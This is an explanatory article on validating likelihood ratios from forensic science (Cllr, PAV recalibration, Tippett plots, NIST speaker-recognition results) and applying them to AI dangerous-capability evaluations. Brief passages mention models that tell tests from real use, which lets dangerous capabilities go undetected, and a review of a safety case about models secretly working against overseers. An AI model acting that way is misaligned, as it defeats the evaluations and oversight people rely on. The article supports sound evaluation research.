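# Forensic validation methods for AI dangerous-capability results reported as likelihood ratios

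## Likelihood ratios, calibration and tests for dangerous AI capabilities

A likelihood ratio (LR) measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis (H1) is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the second (H2) is true. An LR of 20 means that the evidence is twenty times as probable under H1 as under H2. An LR of 1/20 favours H2 by the same factor, and an LR of 1 favours neither. Forensic scientists use LRs to report comparisons of voices, glass fragments and written texts, where H1 is usually that two samples share a source and H2 that they do not. They have also developed methods for checking whether the LRs a system produces are correct.

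AI developers have a similar reporting problem. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks on its own. In LR terms, H1 is that the model has the dangerous capability, H2 is that it lacks it, and the evidence is the test result. Developers generally don't report these results as LRs. Nobody appears to have published the standard forensic validation measures for a dangerous-capability test, so evidence on how well those measures would work has to come from related AI problems.

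### Updating odds

Odds are another way of writing a probability: a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, takes a simple form in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

The prior odds are the odds of H1 against H2 before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability, and then learns of a test result with an LR of 20. The prior odds of 1 to 99 become posterior odds of 20 to 99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. The same result would take a reader who started at 10% to 69%, and one who started at even odds to 95%. "LR = 20" means "95% likely" only for a reader who started at even odds, and it is a common mistake to read it that way whatever the prior.

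Statisticians often use logarithms because they turn multiplication into addition. In base 10, the log odds in the example start at about −2.0, and the evidence adds 1.3, giving −0.7. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) uses the older name "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of the LR, and traces its theory to work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing in the 1940s. Weights from separate pieces of evidence can be added if the pieces are independent given H1 and given H2. Two biology quizzes with much the same questions don't meet that condition, so adding their weights would count the same evidence twice.

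In court, the judge or jury sets the prior odds and the expert provides the LR. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026), a study of how to identify the writer of a text, follows this division and explains that the ratio's numerator measures similarity and its denominator measures typicality. A punctuation habit shared by a suspect and an anonymous letter-writer is weak evidence that they are the same person if half the population has that habit. Similarly, a high test score is weak evidence that an AI model has a dangerous capability if models without the capability also score highly.

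### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Most systems begin with a score, a raw number that has no fixed meaning as evidence. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) describes two steps. A program first compares two recordings and produces a score for how alike the voices are. A statistical model then calculates how probable that score is if the recordings are of one speaker and if they are of two, and divides the first probability by the second. The second step is necessary even when the score already has the mathematical form of a likelihood ratio, because in practice such a score can't be trusted as one without it.

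A pass rate on an AI test is a score in this sense. Suppose a model solves 65% of the tasks (the figures here are invented). If 40% of models with the capability score between 60% and 70%, and 2% of models without it do, the result has an LR of 20. On an easier test where those shares are 40% and 20%, the same pass rate has an LR of 2.

*Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) sets out two separate requirements for an LR system, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the system ranks H1-true cases above H2-true cases. Calibration is how well the size of its LRs matches the strength of the evidence. Squaring every LR would leave the ranking unchanged, but it would turn an LR of 20 into 400 and move a reader with a 1% prior to 80% instead of 17%. A system that always outputs an LR of 1 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it cannot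 distinguish H1-true cases from H2-true cases.

### What calibration requires

Weather forecasting supplies the familiar version of the idea: over many days with a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on 30% of them. For LRs the requirement is that an output of x occurs x times as often when H1 is true as when H2 is true:

P(output = x, if H1) / P(output = x, if H2) = x

van Leeuwen and Brümmer condense this into the phrase "the LR of the LR is the LR". The reasoning behind it is short. Take all the scores that a system converts to an LR of 20. If the conversion is right, each of those scores is twenty times as common under H1 as under H2, and so the whole group is too. Treating the output itself as a new piece of evidence and computing its LR gives 20 again.

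The average LR of a calibrated system in H2-true cases is exactly 1. An LR of 20 or more can occur in at most one in twenty H2-true cases, because it must be at least twenty times as frequent when H1 is true. A calibrated system can still produce misleading LRs, meaning those above 1 when H2 is true or below 1 when H1 is true, but calibration limits how often large LRs mislead. Noé and colleagues restate an old theorem that applies when the natural logarithms of calibrated LRs follow a bell curve under each hypothesis. If the mean under H1 is μ, the mean under H2 is −μ, and both curves have a variance of 2μ. With μ = 2, a typical LR in H1-true cases is about 7, and about 16% of LRs are misleading under each hypothesis.

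All of this would hold automatically if the statistical model behind the conversion were accurate, but it usually is not. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer therefore run the system on an independent set of cases where the truth is known and check whether the frequencies agree with the stated LRs. In their experiment, they fitted the conversion on 427,375 voice comparisons from a 2008 evaluation (the calibration data) and tested it on about ten million from 2010 (the validation data). Forensic scientists commonly summarise such a test with the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), which is an average penalty on the LRs, and with Tippett plots, which show how often LRs of each size occur in cases where H1 is true and in cases where H2 is true.

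Suppose an AI evaluator's method reports an LR of 20 for a test result, but when checked on known cases, it gives that output for 20% of capable models and 4% of incapable ones. The correct LR is the ratio of those two rates, which is 5. A reader who initially put the probability that the model is capable at 1% would raise it to 17% based on the reported LR, but should raise it only to about 5%.

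### How developers report dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would raise the risk of severe harm, mainly in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three kinds. A developer may compare a new model with an older one already judged safe, test for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck for attackers, or simulate a long stretch of an attack with and without the model's help. The developer then relates the findings to a capability threshold already written into its safety framework.

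A good example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document it published alongside the model. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-1, concerns whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic ran several automated biology tests relevant to this threshold, and for each it had a level of performance that it would consider notable.

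| Test | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Notable level |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.81 | above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.87 | above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade screening of orders | all criteria met for 1 of 10 pathogens | all 10, by at least one method |

From these and other results, including red-teaming by experts, Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold", and treated the model as if they did. The reason for this uncertainty is not clear from the scores. The model scored more than twice the experts' average on the image questions, but Anthropic evidently does not consider this conclusive, and a reader cannot tell how often a model without CB-1 capability would score 0.58. Small changes to a test also affect the scores. Claude Mythos 5 scores higher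 than Claude Opus 5 on the updated version of the image questions (0.59 to 0.55) but lower on the old version (0.56 to 0.59). Anthropic reasonably considers these differences unimportant for CB-1, but any table for converting scores to LRs would have to be specific to one version of the test.

Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. It relied heavily on the model's weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgment and a lack of new ideas. It classed a test of automated influence campaigns as "inconclusive", partly because models now score too close to the top for the test to separate them. The company also notes that once safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed it. This is sensible for deciding on safeguards, but it leaves outsiders with less information about the capability.

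OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its model Astra. One way a model can meet that threshold is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. "Cannot rule out" is compatible with a probability of 5% or 80%, and OpenAI gave no measure in the announcement of how much the test results had changed its view.

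AI developers now commonly report that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

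Outside evaluators also state their conclusions in words. In November, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. For the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had relied mainly on background knowledge of trends and earlier models and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It added a few tests of its own over ten business days. "Unlikely" is a posterior judgment that combines what METR believed beforehand with what it learned from the evidence, and a reader cannot separate the two.

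The nearest thing to an LR in current guidance is the "rule in" or "rule out" score. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one example answer, a score below 60% is "strong evidence against" the capability, while a higher score is only "some evidence for" it. LRs can express this difference in strength. If 2% of models with the capability and 50% of those without it score below 60% (again invented figures), a low score has an LR of 1/25 and a high score an LR of about 2. The standard's checklist includes uncertainty measures and human baselines, but not those two percentages.

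### The case for a likelihood ratio, and the doubts

An LR is attractive mainly because it separates the strength of a result from the reader's prior. A regulator who thinks a capability much more probable than the developer does could use the developer's LR and reach a different posterior without disputing the test. LRs would also make disagreements easier to locate. Parv Mahajan, in a 2026 forum post on the system card for Claude Opus 5, accepts Anthropic's conclusions on chemical and biological risk but calls the reasoning "deeply flawed". Such a critic can correct little in a bare verdict, whereas an LR is a claim about how often capable and incapable models produce a given result, which others can test. They could also test stated posterior probabilities, but those depend on how common capable models are in the test set.

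*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not secretly work against their overseers. The reviewers thought LRs could formalise the weighing of evidence, but declined to give point estimates in their main text because the probabilities would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment. Frequencies from known cases could replace some of the guesswork, and a single LR for a whole bundle of tests would avoid counting the overlap twice. The disputes about what the tests show are harder to resolve, because an LR that is correct for whether a model passes tests of this kind can be badly wrong for whether it is dangerous in use.

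*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives LRs from counts of harmful outputs, but its formulas give the right answer only if their assumptions hold. To check an LR of 20 for a new model on a given task, an evaluator following forensic practice would run the same test in the same way on other models, some known to have the capability and some known to lack it, and count how often each group gets an LR of 20. Speaker recognition researchers can do this because they know who was talking in each recording. For AI models, even the labels for such a study are hard to get, since Anthropic says it is difficult to say with full confidence whether its model passes CB-1.

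## Speaker recognition and the log-likelihood-ratio cost

The log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) comes from research on automatic speaker recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its speaker recognition evaluations in 1996. Research groups receive thousands of pairs of telephone recordings, and their systems must decide for each pair whether the same person is speaking in both (H1) or not (H2). NIST knows the answers and can score every system. Until 2006, NIST's main measure was a cost that depended on a single decision threshold, so it barely tested the size of a system's LRs.

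### A cost tied to one threshold

Przybocki, Martin and Le, in *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles*, describe the older method. For each pair, a system gives a yes-or-no decision and a confidence score. A miss is a "no" when the speaker is the same, and a false alarm is a "yes" when the speakers differ. NIST combines the two error rates into one cost:

cost = 10 × 0.01 × miss rate + 1 × 0.99 × false-alarm rate

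These weights represent a hypothetical user who expects 1% of pairs to match and considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. The actual share of matching pairs in the test can be quite different. NIST then divides the result by 0.1, which is what a system would get by answering "no" every time, so a system that cannot tell speakers apart scores 1.

The prior odds are 1 to 99, and a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, so "yes" is the better answer once the posterior odds reach 1 to 10. A user with correct LRs could therefore answer "yes" whenever the LR is at least 99/10, or 9.9. An LR of 20 and an LR of 400 both lead to "yes", so reporting 400 when the correct value is 20 does not increase the NIST cost. A user with different priors or costs would need another threshold, and the NIST cost does not measure how well the system would perform there. Research groups usually found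 their thresholds by trial and error on older recordings, and they would have had to repeat the work for each new kind of user.

Niko Brümmer, an engineer at the South African company Spescom DataVoice, proposed an alternative at ISCA's speaker recognition workshop *ODYSSEY 2004*. Brümmer and du Preez (2006) developed it at length in *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*. Their method averages the cost over a wide range of users with different priors and costs. They also showed how to split the result into parts due to discrimination and calibration, and tried the method on three speaker detection systems.

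NIST (2006) added the new measure to that year's evaluation plan. It suggested that groups submit LRs as their scores, because an LR doesn't depend on any user's priors or costs, and asked them to declare whether their scores could be read as LRs. NIST would also compute Cllr for scores declared to be LRs, but the old cost remained the primary measure. According to Przybocki and colleagues, 39 organisations or teams registered for the 2006 evaluation, far more than for any earlier one.

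### Averaging over all thresholds

The formula comes from averaging the costs of errors over many users whose decision thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each user starts at even odds and acts as if H1 were true whenever its posterior probability is at least the user's threshold, t. The threshold reflects how bad the user considers each kind of error, so someone who acts at a probability of 10% must think misses much worse than false alarms. Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, set the cost of a miss at 1/t and the cost of a false alarm at 1/(1 − t), which makes t the best threshold for that user.

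Suppose the system reports an LR of 4. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of H1 is 0.8. If H2 is true, every user with a threshold up to 0.8 raises a false alarm, and the average cost is the integral of 1/(1 − t) from 0 to 0.8, which is −ln(0.2), or 1.61. If H1 is true, only users with thresholds above 0.8 make an error, a miss, and the average cost is the integral of 1/t from 0.8 to 1, which is −ln(0.8), or 0.22.

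In both cases the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the system led users to give to the truth. Starting from even odds, that probability is LR/(1 + LR) when H1 is true and 1/(1 + LR) when H2 is true. With logarithms in base 2, the penalties become log2(1 + 1/LR) and log2(1 + LR), and their average over a set of known cases is Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log2(1 + 1/LR) over H1-true cases + mean of log2(1 + LR) over H2-true cases]

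Taking a separate mean for each hypothesis stops the more numerous kind of case from dominating, which matters because NIST's test sets contain far more different-speaker pairs than same-speaker pairs.

Cllr is a cross-entropy, which is the average of −log2 of the probability that a forecaster gave to what turned out to be true. The forecaster here is a reader who starts at even odds and updates on each LR. An empirical cross-entropy (ECE) plot shows the result for other prior odds, calculated by multiplying the LR in each term by those odds and replacing the two weights of ½ with the prior probabilities of H1 and H2.

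Cllr can also be interpreted in terms of error rates. Suppose that users treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but start from different prior odds. Plotting the probability of a wrong decision against the logarithm of the prior odds gives what Brümmer and du Preez call an applied probability of error curve. Cllr is the area under that curve divided by the area under the curve for users who go by their prior odds alone. A Cllr of 0.2 thus means that the system removes 80% of the error, summed over all prior odds.

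### What the values mean

A Cllr of 0 would require an infinite LR in every H1-true case and an LR of 0 in every H2-true case. A system that always outputs an LR of 1 incurs log2(2) = 1 in each case and has a Cllr of exactly 1. Ramos-Castro, Gonzalez-Rodriguez and Ortega-Garcia (2006), in *Likelihood Ratio Calibration in a Transparent and Testable Forensic Speaker Recognition Framework*, interpret 1 − Cllr as the amount of information, in bits, that the system delivers to a user who starts at even odds. (Their printed formula lacks the factor of ½, without which the uninformative system would score 2.)

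Cllr can exceed 1 because the penalty for a misleading LR has no upper limit. For an LR of 1,000, the penalty is only 0.001 if H1 is true but almost 10 if H2 is true. A system can improve on an LR of 1 by at most 1 bit per case, so it takes at least nine perfect answers in other H2-true cases to offset one such error. If Cllr is above 1, users who start at even odds would on average do better to ignore the system. A single LR of 0 in an H1-true case makes Cllr infinite. This would happen to a developer that even once wrongly reported a test result as making a dangerous capability impossible, however good its other results were.

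A Cllr between 0 and 1 can come from weak evidence, wrong LRs or both. The bell-curve example from Noé and colleagues with μ = 2 is perfectly calibrated and has a Cllr of about 0.51. All of that loss arises because the evidence is often too weak to separate the hypotheses, so no correction to the LRs could remove it.

### Why honest LRs score best

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the truth is known. It is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by stating the probability they believe. Suppose that a particular score occurs r times as often in H1-true cases as in H2-true cases, and the system converts this score to an LR of x. The contribution of these cases to Cllr is proportional to

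r × log2(1 + 1/x) + log2(1 + x)

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives x = r. The penalty is lowest when the stated LR is the correct one, and it rises as x moves away from r in either direction.

The evaluator's method from the previous section reports an LR of 20 for a result that 20% of capable models and 4% of incapable models produce, so the correct LR is 5. Models with this result add 0.095 to Cllr if the method reports 20, 0.078 if it reports 5, and 0.090 if it reports an overcautious 2. The count of misleading LRs would be the same in all three cases, because each LR is above 1 and therefore misleading for the same 4% of incapable models.

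The old NIST cost is also a proper scoring rule, but only in a weak sense, because the correct LR minimizes the expected penalty but many incorrect LRs do equally well. Brümmer and du Preez call such a rule non-strict. The logarithmic rule behind Cllr is strict, so any departure from the correct LR raises the expected penalty. Brümmer's doctoral thesis, *Measuring, refining and calibrating speaker and language information extracted from speech* (2010), treats both as members of one family of measures, ranging from the error rate at a single prior to the logarithmic rule, which summarizes performance over many uses.

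### A worked example

Eight invented cases show how the measure behaves. The H1-true cases have LRs of 100, 20, 5 and 0.5, and the H2-true cases have LRs of 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 4. The table sorts the cases by LR and shows the effect of cubing every LR.

| True hypothesis | LR | Penalty | LR cubed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.000001 | 0.000 |
| H2 | 0.05 | 0.070 | 0.000125 | 0.000 |
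| H2 | 0.2 | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| H1 | 0.5 | 1.585 | 0.125 | 3.170 |
| H2 | 4 | 2.322 | 64 | 6.022 |
| H1 | 5 | 0.263 | 125 | 0.011 |
| H1 | 20 | 0.070 | 8,000 | 0.000 |
| H1 | 100 | 0.014 | 1,000,000 | 0.000 |
| **Cllr** | | **0.58** | | **1.15** |

Each hypothesis has four cases, so Cllr is the average of the eight penalties. The mean penalty is 0.48 for the H1-true cases and 0.67 for the H2-true cases, which gives a Cllr of 0.58. The two misleading LRs, 0.5 and 4, account for 85% of the total penalty.

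Cubing every LR leaves the order of the cases unchanged and makes the six correct LRs appear stronger. But their penalties were already small and fall by less than 0.7 in total, while the penalties for the two misleading LRs rise by 5.3. Cllr doubles to 1.15, which is worse than reporting an LR of 1 every time. Taking the square root of every LR, which understates the evidence, also raises Cllr, but only slightly, to 0.60.

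### Separating discrimination from calibration

The original and the cubed LRs rank the cases identically, so the difference between 0.58 and 1.15 must be due to calibration. Calculating how much of each figure is due to calibration requires the lowest Cllr that this ranking allows. The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm finds it by using the true answers to replace the LRs with the best possible values that keep the cases in the same order. For the eight cases it works as follows.

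1. Sort the cases from the lowest LR to the highest. The true hypotheses are then H2, H2, H2, H1, H2, H1, H1, H1.
2. Give each H1-true case a probability of 1 and each H2-true case a probability of 0: 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.
3. Look for neighbours where the probability falls. The only fall is from the fourth case to the fifth, whose original LRs were 0.5 and 4.
4. Pool the two cases and give both the proportion of H1-true cases among them, which is ½: 0, 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1, 1. The sequence no longer falls anywhere, so the pooling stops.
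5. Turn each probability into odds and divide by the odds of H1 in the whole set, here 4 to 4. The new LRs are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and infinity for the last three.

After recalibration, six cases have no penalty, and the two pooled cases have a penalty of 1 each. The recalibrated Cllr, written Cllr-min, is 2/8, or 0.25. The rest of the original Cllr, written Cllr-cal, is the loss attributed to calibration.

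| | Cllr | Cllr-min | Cllr-cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LRs | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Cubed LRs | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Cllr-min is the same in both rows because PAV uses only the order of the LRs. In larger data sets, a pooled group often has a lower average than the group before it, so the algorithm pools those two too. It always finishes because each pooling leaves one fewer group.

Pooling is the right response to a fall because of how the penalty changes when cases share a probability. It is lowest when the shared probability equals the proportion of those cases that are H1-true, and it never decreases as the probability moves further from that proportion. In the example, the ideal probabilities would be 1 for the fourth case and 0 for the fifth, but under the ordering rule the fourth cannot be higher than the fifth. The best allowed choice is therefore to give both cases a probability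 of ½.

Statisticians had known since 1955 that PAV is optimal for the logarithmic penalty, and later proofs covered other convex penalties. The cost at a single threshold isn't convex, because it jumps when a probability crosses the threshold. Brümmer and du Preez (2013) extended the proof to all the proper scoring rules in their family, including those that jump, and showed that the resulting LRs are optimal at any prior odds. One recalibration therefore gives the lowest achievable value of both Cllr and the old NIST cost. Forensic statisticians still rely on this result, for example in *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods for the Rare Type Match Problem* (2026).

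Step 5 cancels the prior odds, so the LR that PAV gives to a group is the share of all H1-true cases that fall in the group, divided by the share of all H2-true cases that do. This matches the definition of calibration from the previous section, so PAV's output is perfectly calibrated on the data used to fit it.

When PAV serves as a benchmark, it need not be fitted to any other data. Brümmer and George Doddington make this point in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013), which uses PAV as the reference for systems in NIST's 2012 evaluation. They fitted it with the true answers from that evaluation, while the competing methods had to be trained on separate development data. PAV would no longer have been optimal if it had been fitted to the development data too. Cllr-min is thus a benchmark that relies on answers unavailable to any working system. The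 infinite LRs in the example would also be reckless in a real report, because they rest on three cases. For their own speaker recognition work, Brümmer and du Preez use smoother conversions with only a few adjustable numbers, and use PAV only to judge those conversions. Critics object that PAV overfits even in this role, which would make Cllr-min too low and Cllr-cal too high.

### Results from the NIST evaluations

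*Fusion of heterogeneous speaker recognition systems in the STBU submission*, by Brümmer, Burget and colleagues, gives the most detailed published figures from the period. STBU was a consortium of four South African, Dutch and Czech institutions. Its main entry, STBU-1, combined ten component systems (an optional version added an eleventh). The fused score was a weighted sum of the components' scores plus a constant. The researchers built the components with recordings from 2004 and earlier, fitted the weights on the 2005 evaluation and tested the result on the new recordings of 2006. They did not build the components with the 2005 data because the scores on those recordings would then have been too good, and weights fitted to them would have been wrong for new recordings.

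The researchers chose the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Logistic regression minimises Cllr when it gives the two hypotheses equal weight, so a group can train its system on the same measure used to evaluate it. For STBU-1, the researchers shifted the weighting to suit NIST's old cost. For a variant, STBU-3, they converted the fused score once more, using a conversion fitted with equal weighting that kept the LRs between a minimum and a maximum.

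| System and test recordings | Cllr | Cllr-min | Cllr-cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| STBU-1, all 2006 pairs | 0.198 | 0.152 | 0.046 |
| STBU-3, all 2006 pairs | 0.188 | 0.152 | 0.036 |
| One component, uncalibrated, 2005 pairs | 0.629 | 0.220 | 0.409 |
| Same component, calibrated, 2006 pairs | 0.262 | 0.220 | 0.042 |
| STBU-1, both recordings in English | 0.148 | 0.101 | 0.047 |
| STBU-1, both in the same other language | 0.721 | 0.099 | 0.622 |
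| STBU-1, one in English and one not | 0.199 | 0.180 | 0.019 |

On the full 2006 test, calibration loss made up about a quarter of STBU-1's Cllr. The extra conversion in STBU-3 reduced this loss by a fifth but slightly raised the old NIST cost, from 0.0263 to 0.0274. The best achievable cost was 0.0214 (all three figures are before NIST's division by 0.1). STBU-3 was therefore better than STBU-1 over the whole range of uses, despite being slightly worse at NIST's threshold.

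The contrast is sharper for the single component from the Dutch institute TNO. In 2005 its raw scores worked well with a fixed threshold, with an old cost of 0.0198, only 5% above the best achievable 0.0189. But when the same scores were read as logarithms of LRs, their Cllr was nearly three times Cllr-min. In 2006, with calibration, the old cost was 17% above its minimum, while Cllr was only 19% above Cllr-min. The recordings differ between the two years, so the change can't be attributed to calibration alone. Still, the 2005 results show that a system can make nearly optimal decisions at one threshold while its scores are badly wrong as LRs. An AI developer's "notable level" on a test is a threshold of this kind, and a good record at that level would be little evidence that an LR calculated from the score is accurate.

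Ramos-Castro and colleagues found that the method used to convert scores to LRs can also cancel an advantage in discrimination. They ran 10,618 comparisons from NIST's 2005 evaluation through one recognition system, with three ways of estimating how much a suspect's own scores vary. When they had only two of these scores per suspect, one method discriminated slightly better than the simplest alternative but had the worst Cllr of the three. Its equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common, was 8.24% against 8.35%. This method set the spread of the suspect's scores so that 5% of them would fall below the level that 5% of other speakers' scores exceed. Every suspect was therefore assigned the same overlap, which was not checked against data. The method that adjusted a general estimate using each suspect's actual scores did best on both discrimination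 and calibration.

Bad calibration can even damage discrimination if a system acts on its own scores. NIST allowed systems to update their model of a speaker with any test recording they had accepted as that person's. Brümmer and colleagues tried this with the TNO component. On the 2005 data, for which they had tuned the acceptance threshold, only 1.1% of the updates used the wrong person's voice, and Cllr-min fell from 0.220 to 0.171. On the 2006 data, 13.9% of the updates were wrong, and Cllr-min barely changed, at 0.219. A stricter threshold, chosen after the evaluation, lowered Cllr-min to 0.182.

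These results are limited as evidence about the field because NIST's rules let each group publish its own results but not its competitors', so the figures come only from groups that chose to report them. However, Brümmer and colleagues add that five of the best-performing systems in 2006 were calibrated with logistic regression and made their decisions at the theoretical threshold of 9.9 instead of searching for one. All five had only a small gap between their actual and their best achievable cost.

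The language results are the most direct evidence on whether calibration holds when conditions change. STBU-1 distinguished speakers as well in other languages as in English, with a Cllr-min of 0.10 for both. But its LRs for the non-English pairs were so poorly calibrated that they delivered only 0.28 of the achievable 0.90 bits of information. The likely cause was a step that adjusted each score by comparing the recording with a set of mostly English speakers. Non-English recordings resembled those speakers less, which raised their adjusted scores whether or not the two voices belonged to the same person, so the system produced too many false alarms. When only one recording in a pair was in English, speakers were harder to tell apart but the LRs were well calibrated, perhaps because the English recording kept the adjustment roughly right.

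The overall Cllr of 0.198 does not show this failure, because non-English pairs made up only 14% of the H1-true cases and 6% of the H2-true ones. A check of the ranking would also have missed it. An evaluator could make the same mistake by fitting LRs to one type of AI task and then confirming only that scores on another type still ranked models correctly. Brümmer and colleagues also report that calibration was somewhat poorer for most participants in 2006 than in the two previous evaluations. They doubted that better fusion and calibration methods would solve the problem, and thought the component systems would have to become less sensitive to changes in the recordings.

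## Forensic voice comparison, Tippett plots and the conditions of a case

NIST's evaluations measure how well a speaker recognition system performs on average over thousands of pairs of recordings, but a court considers one pair, typically a recording of an unknown speaker (the questioned recording) and a recording of a suspect (the known recording). An average such as Cllr cannot show whether the LR for that pair is plausible, or whether the test recordings resembled the ones in the case. Forensic scientists therefore add a Tippett plot, which graphs every LR from the validation test, and choose test recordings to match the case.

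### From paint flakes to voices

In 1968, a team led by C. F. Tippett studied how well laboratory tests could distinguish flakes of paint. The team took 2,000 samples from buildings and compared each with all the others, almost two million pairs in total. After the full series of tests, only two pairs of different origin remained indistinguishable.

Evett and Buckleton applied the idea to DNA in *Statistical analysis of STR data* (1996), calling their studies "Tippett experiments". They had DNA profiles from 1,660 people. In the first experiment they simulated cases in which the suspect had left the stain, and the LR exceeded 10,000 in slightly over 65% of them. In the second they compared each person with every other, 1,376,970 pairs in all, and found an LR that high in about 1 pair in 50,000. A calibrated method would give an LR that high in at most 1 in 10,000 such pairs, so the result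 was well within the limit. Evett and Buckleton suggested that experts tell courts how often their method would produce such a large LR if the defendant were not the source.

They drew the results of the two experiments on separate graphs. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) credits Didier Meuwly with first proposing a single plot for both curves, in a 2001 doctoral thesis on speaker recognition.

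### Drawing the plot

The horizontal axis of a Tippett plot is the logarithm of the LR, and the vertical axis runs from 0 to 1. Morrison and colleagues draw the curves as follows:

- For H1-true cases, the height at each point is the share of LRs that are that size or smaller, so the curve rises to the right.
- For H2-true cases, the height is the share of LRs that are that size or larger, so the curve rises to the left.

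With this convention, the height of each curve at LR = 1 is the rate of misleading LRs under its hypothesis. The curves cross at the equal error rate.

Other authors cumulate both curves in the same direction. *Information-theoretical assessment of the performance of likelihood ratio computation methods* (Ramos, Gonzalez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) plots the share of LRs greater than each value under both hypotheses, so both curves fall from left to right. The rate of misleading LRs when H1 is true is then the distance from the H1 curve up to 1, measured at LR = 1. *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification* has a plot of this kind, with H1 meaning that an image is fake. The system gave misleading LRs for 6.9% of fake images, so the H1 curve is at about 0.93 when LR = 1. A reader who assumed the first convention would think the system was wrong about 93%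 of the fakes.

The first convention gives two curves for the eight invented LRs from the previous section. The H1-true curve starts at a height of one quarter at an LR of 0.5 and rises by another quarter at each of 5, 20 and 100. The H2-true curve starts at the same height at an LR of 4 and, moving left, rises by another quarter at each of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01. At LR = 1 both curves are at one quarter, because one of the four LRs for each hypothesis is misleading.

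Cubing the LRs triples their logarithms, which stretches the plot to three times its width and leaves the heights unchanged. The rate of misleading LRs is still one in four under each hypothesis, but the worst misleading LR is 64 instead of 4 in an H2-true case and 1/8 instead of 1/2 in an H1-true case. The plot shows this change as two longer tails on the wrong side of 1, but a table of error rates at LR = 1 would not show it.

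### What the plot adds to Cllr

Very different sets of LRs can have the same Cllr. Suppose a second system outputs an LR of 2 in every H1-true case and 1/2 in every H2-true case. Its Cllr is log2(1.5), or 0.58, the same as for the first system's eight LRs. The second system never misleads, but it badly understates its evidence. The first gives much stronger evidence but misleads in a quarter of cases, so a user who mainly fears a confident mistake would prefer the second. The systems' Tippett plots are very different and show this contrast, which Cllr doesn't.

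The plot also shows the range of LRs that the system produced in testing, which Morrison and colleagues use to check the LR in the case. If the LRs in the validation test ran from 1/1000 to 100 and the LR in the case was 10,000, they would suspect a mistake, perhaps test recordings that did not resemble those in the case. They would accept a value within the range or just beyond it.

The Tippett plot has weaknesses as a way of comparing methods. Ramos and colleagues point out that one method may mislead less often than another under H2 but more often under H1, and the plot gives no rule for choosing between them. It also doesn't measure the harm done by a strongly misleading LR. Two methods with identical discrimination can have very different plots if the log LRs of one are a multiple of the other's, as with the cubed LRs and the originals. Ramos and colleagues recommend ECE plots for such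 comparisons.

### Why it reveals only gross miscalibration

Miscalibrated LRs may be shifted, scaled or both. A shift makes all the LRs too high or all too low, so the curves on a Tippett plot cross away from LR = 1. Scaling puts the LRs too far from 1 or too close to it. Morrison and colleagues illustrate both with artificial data from 50 same-speaker and 200 different-speaker pairs. The uncalibrated LRs are too high and too close together, with a Cllr of 1.068. After calibration, the curves spread out and cross near LR = 1, and Cllr falls to 0.698.

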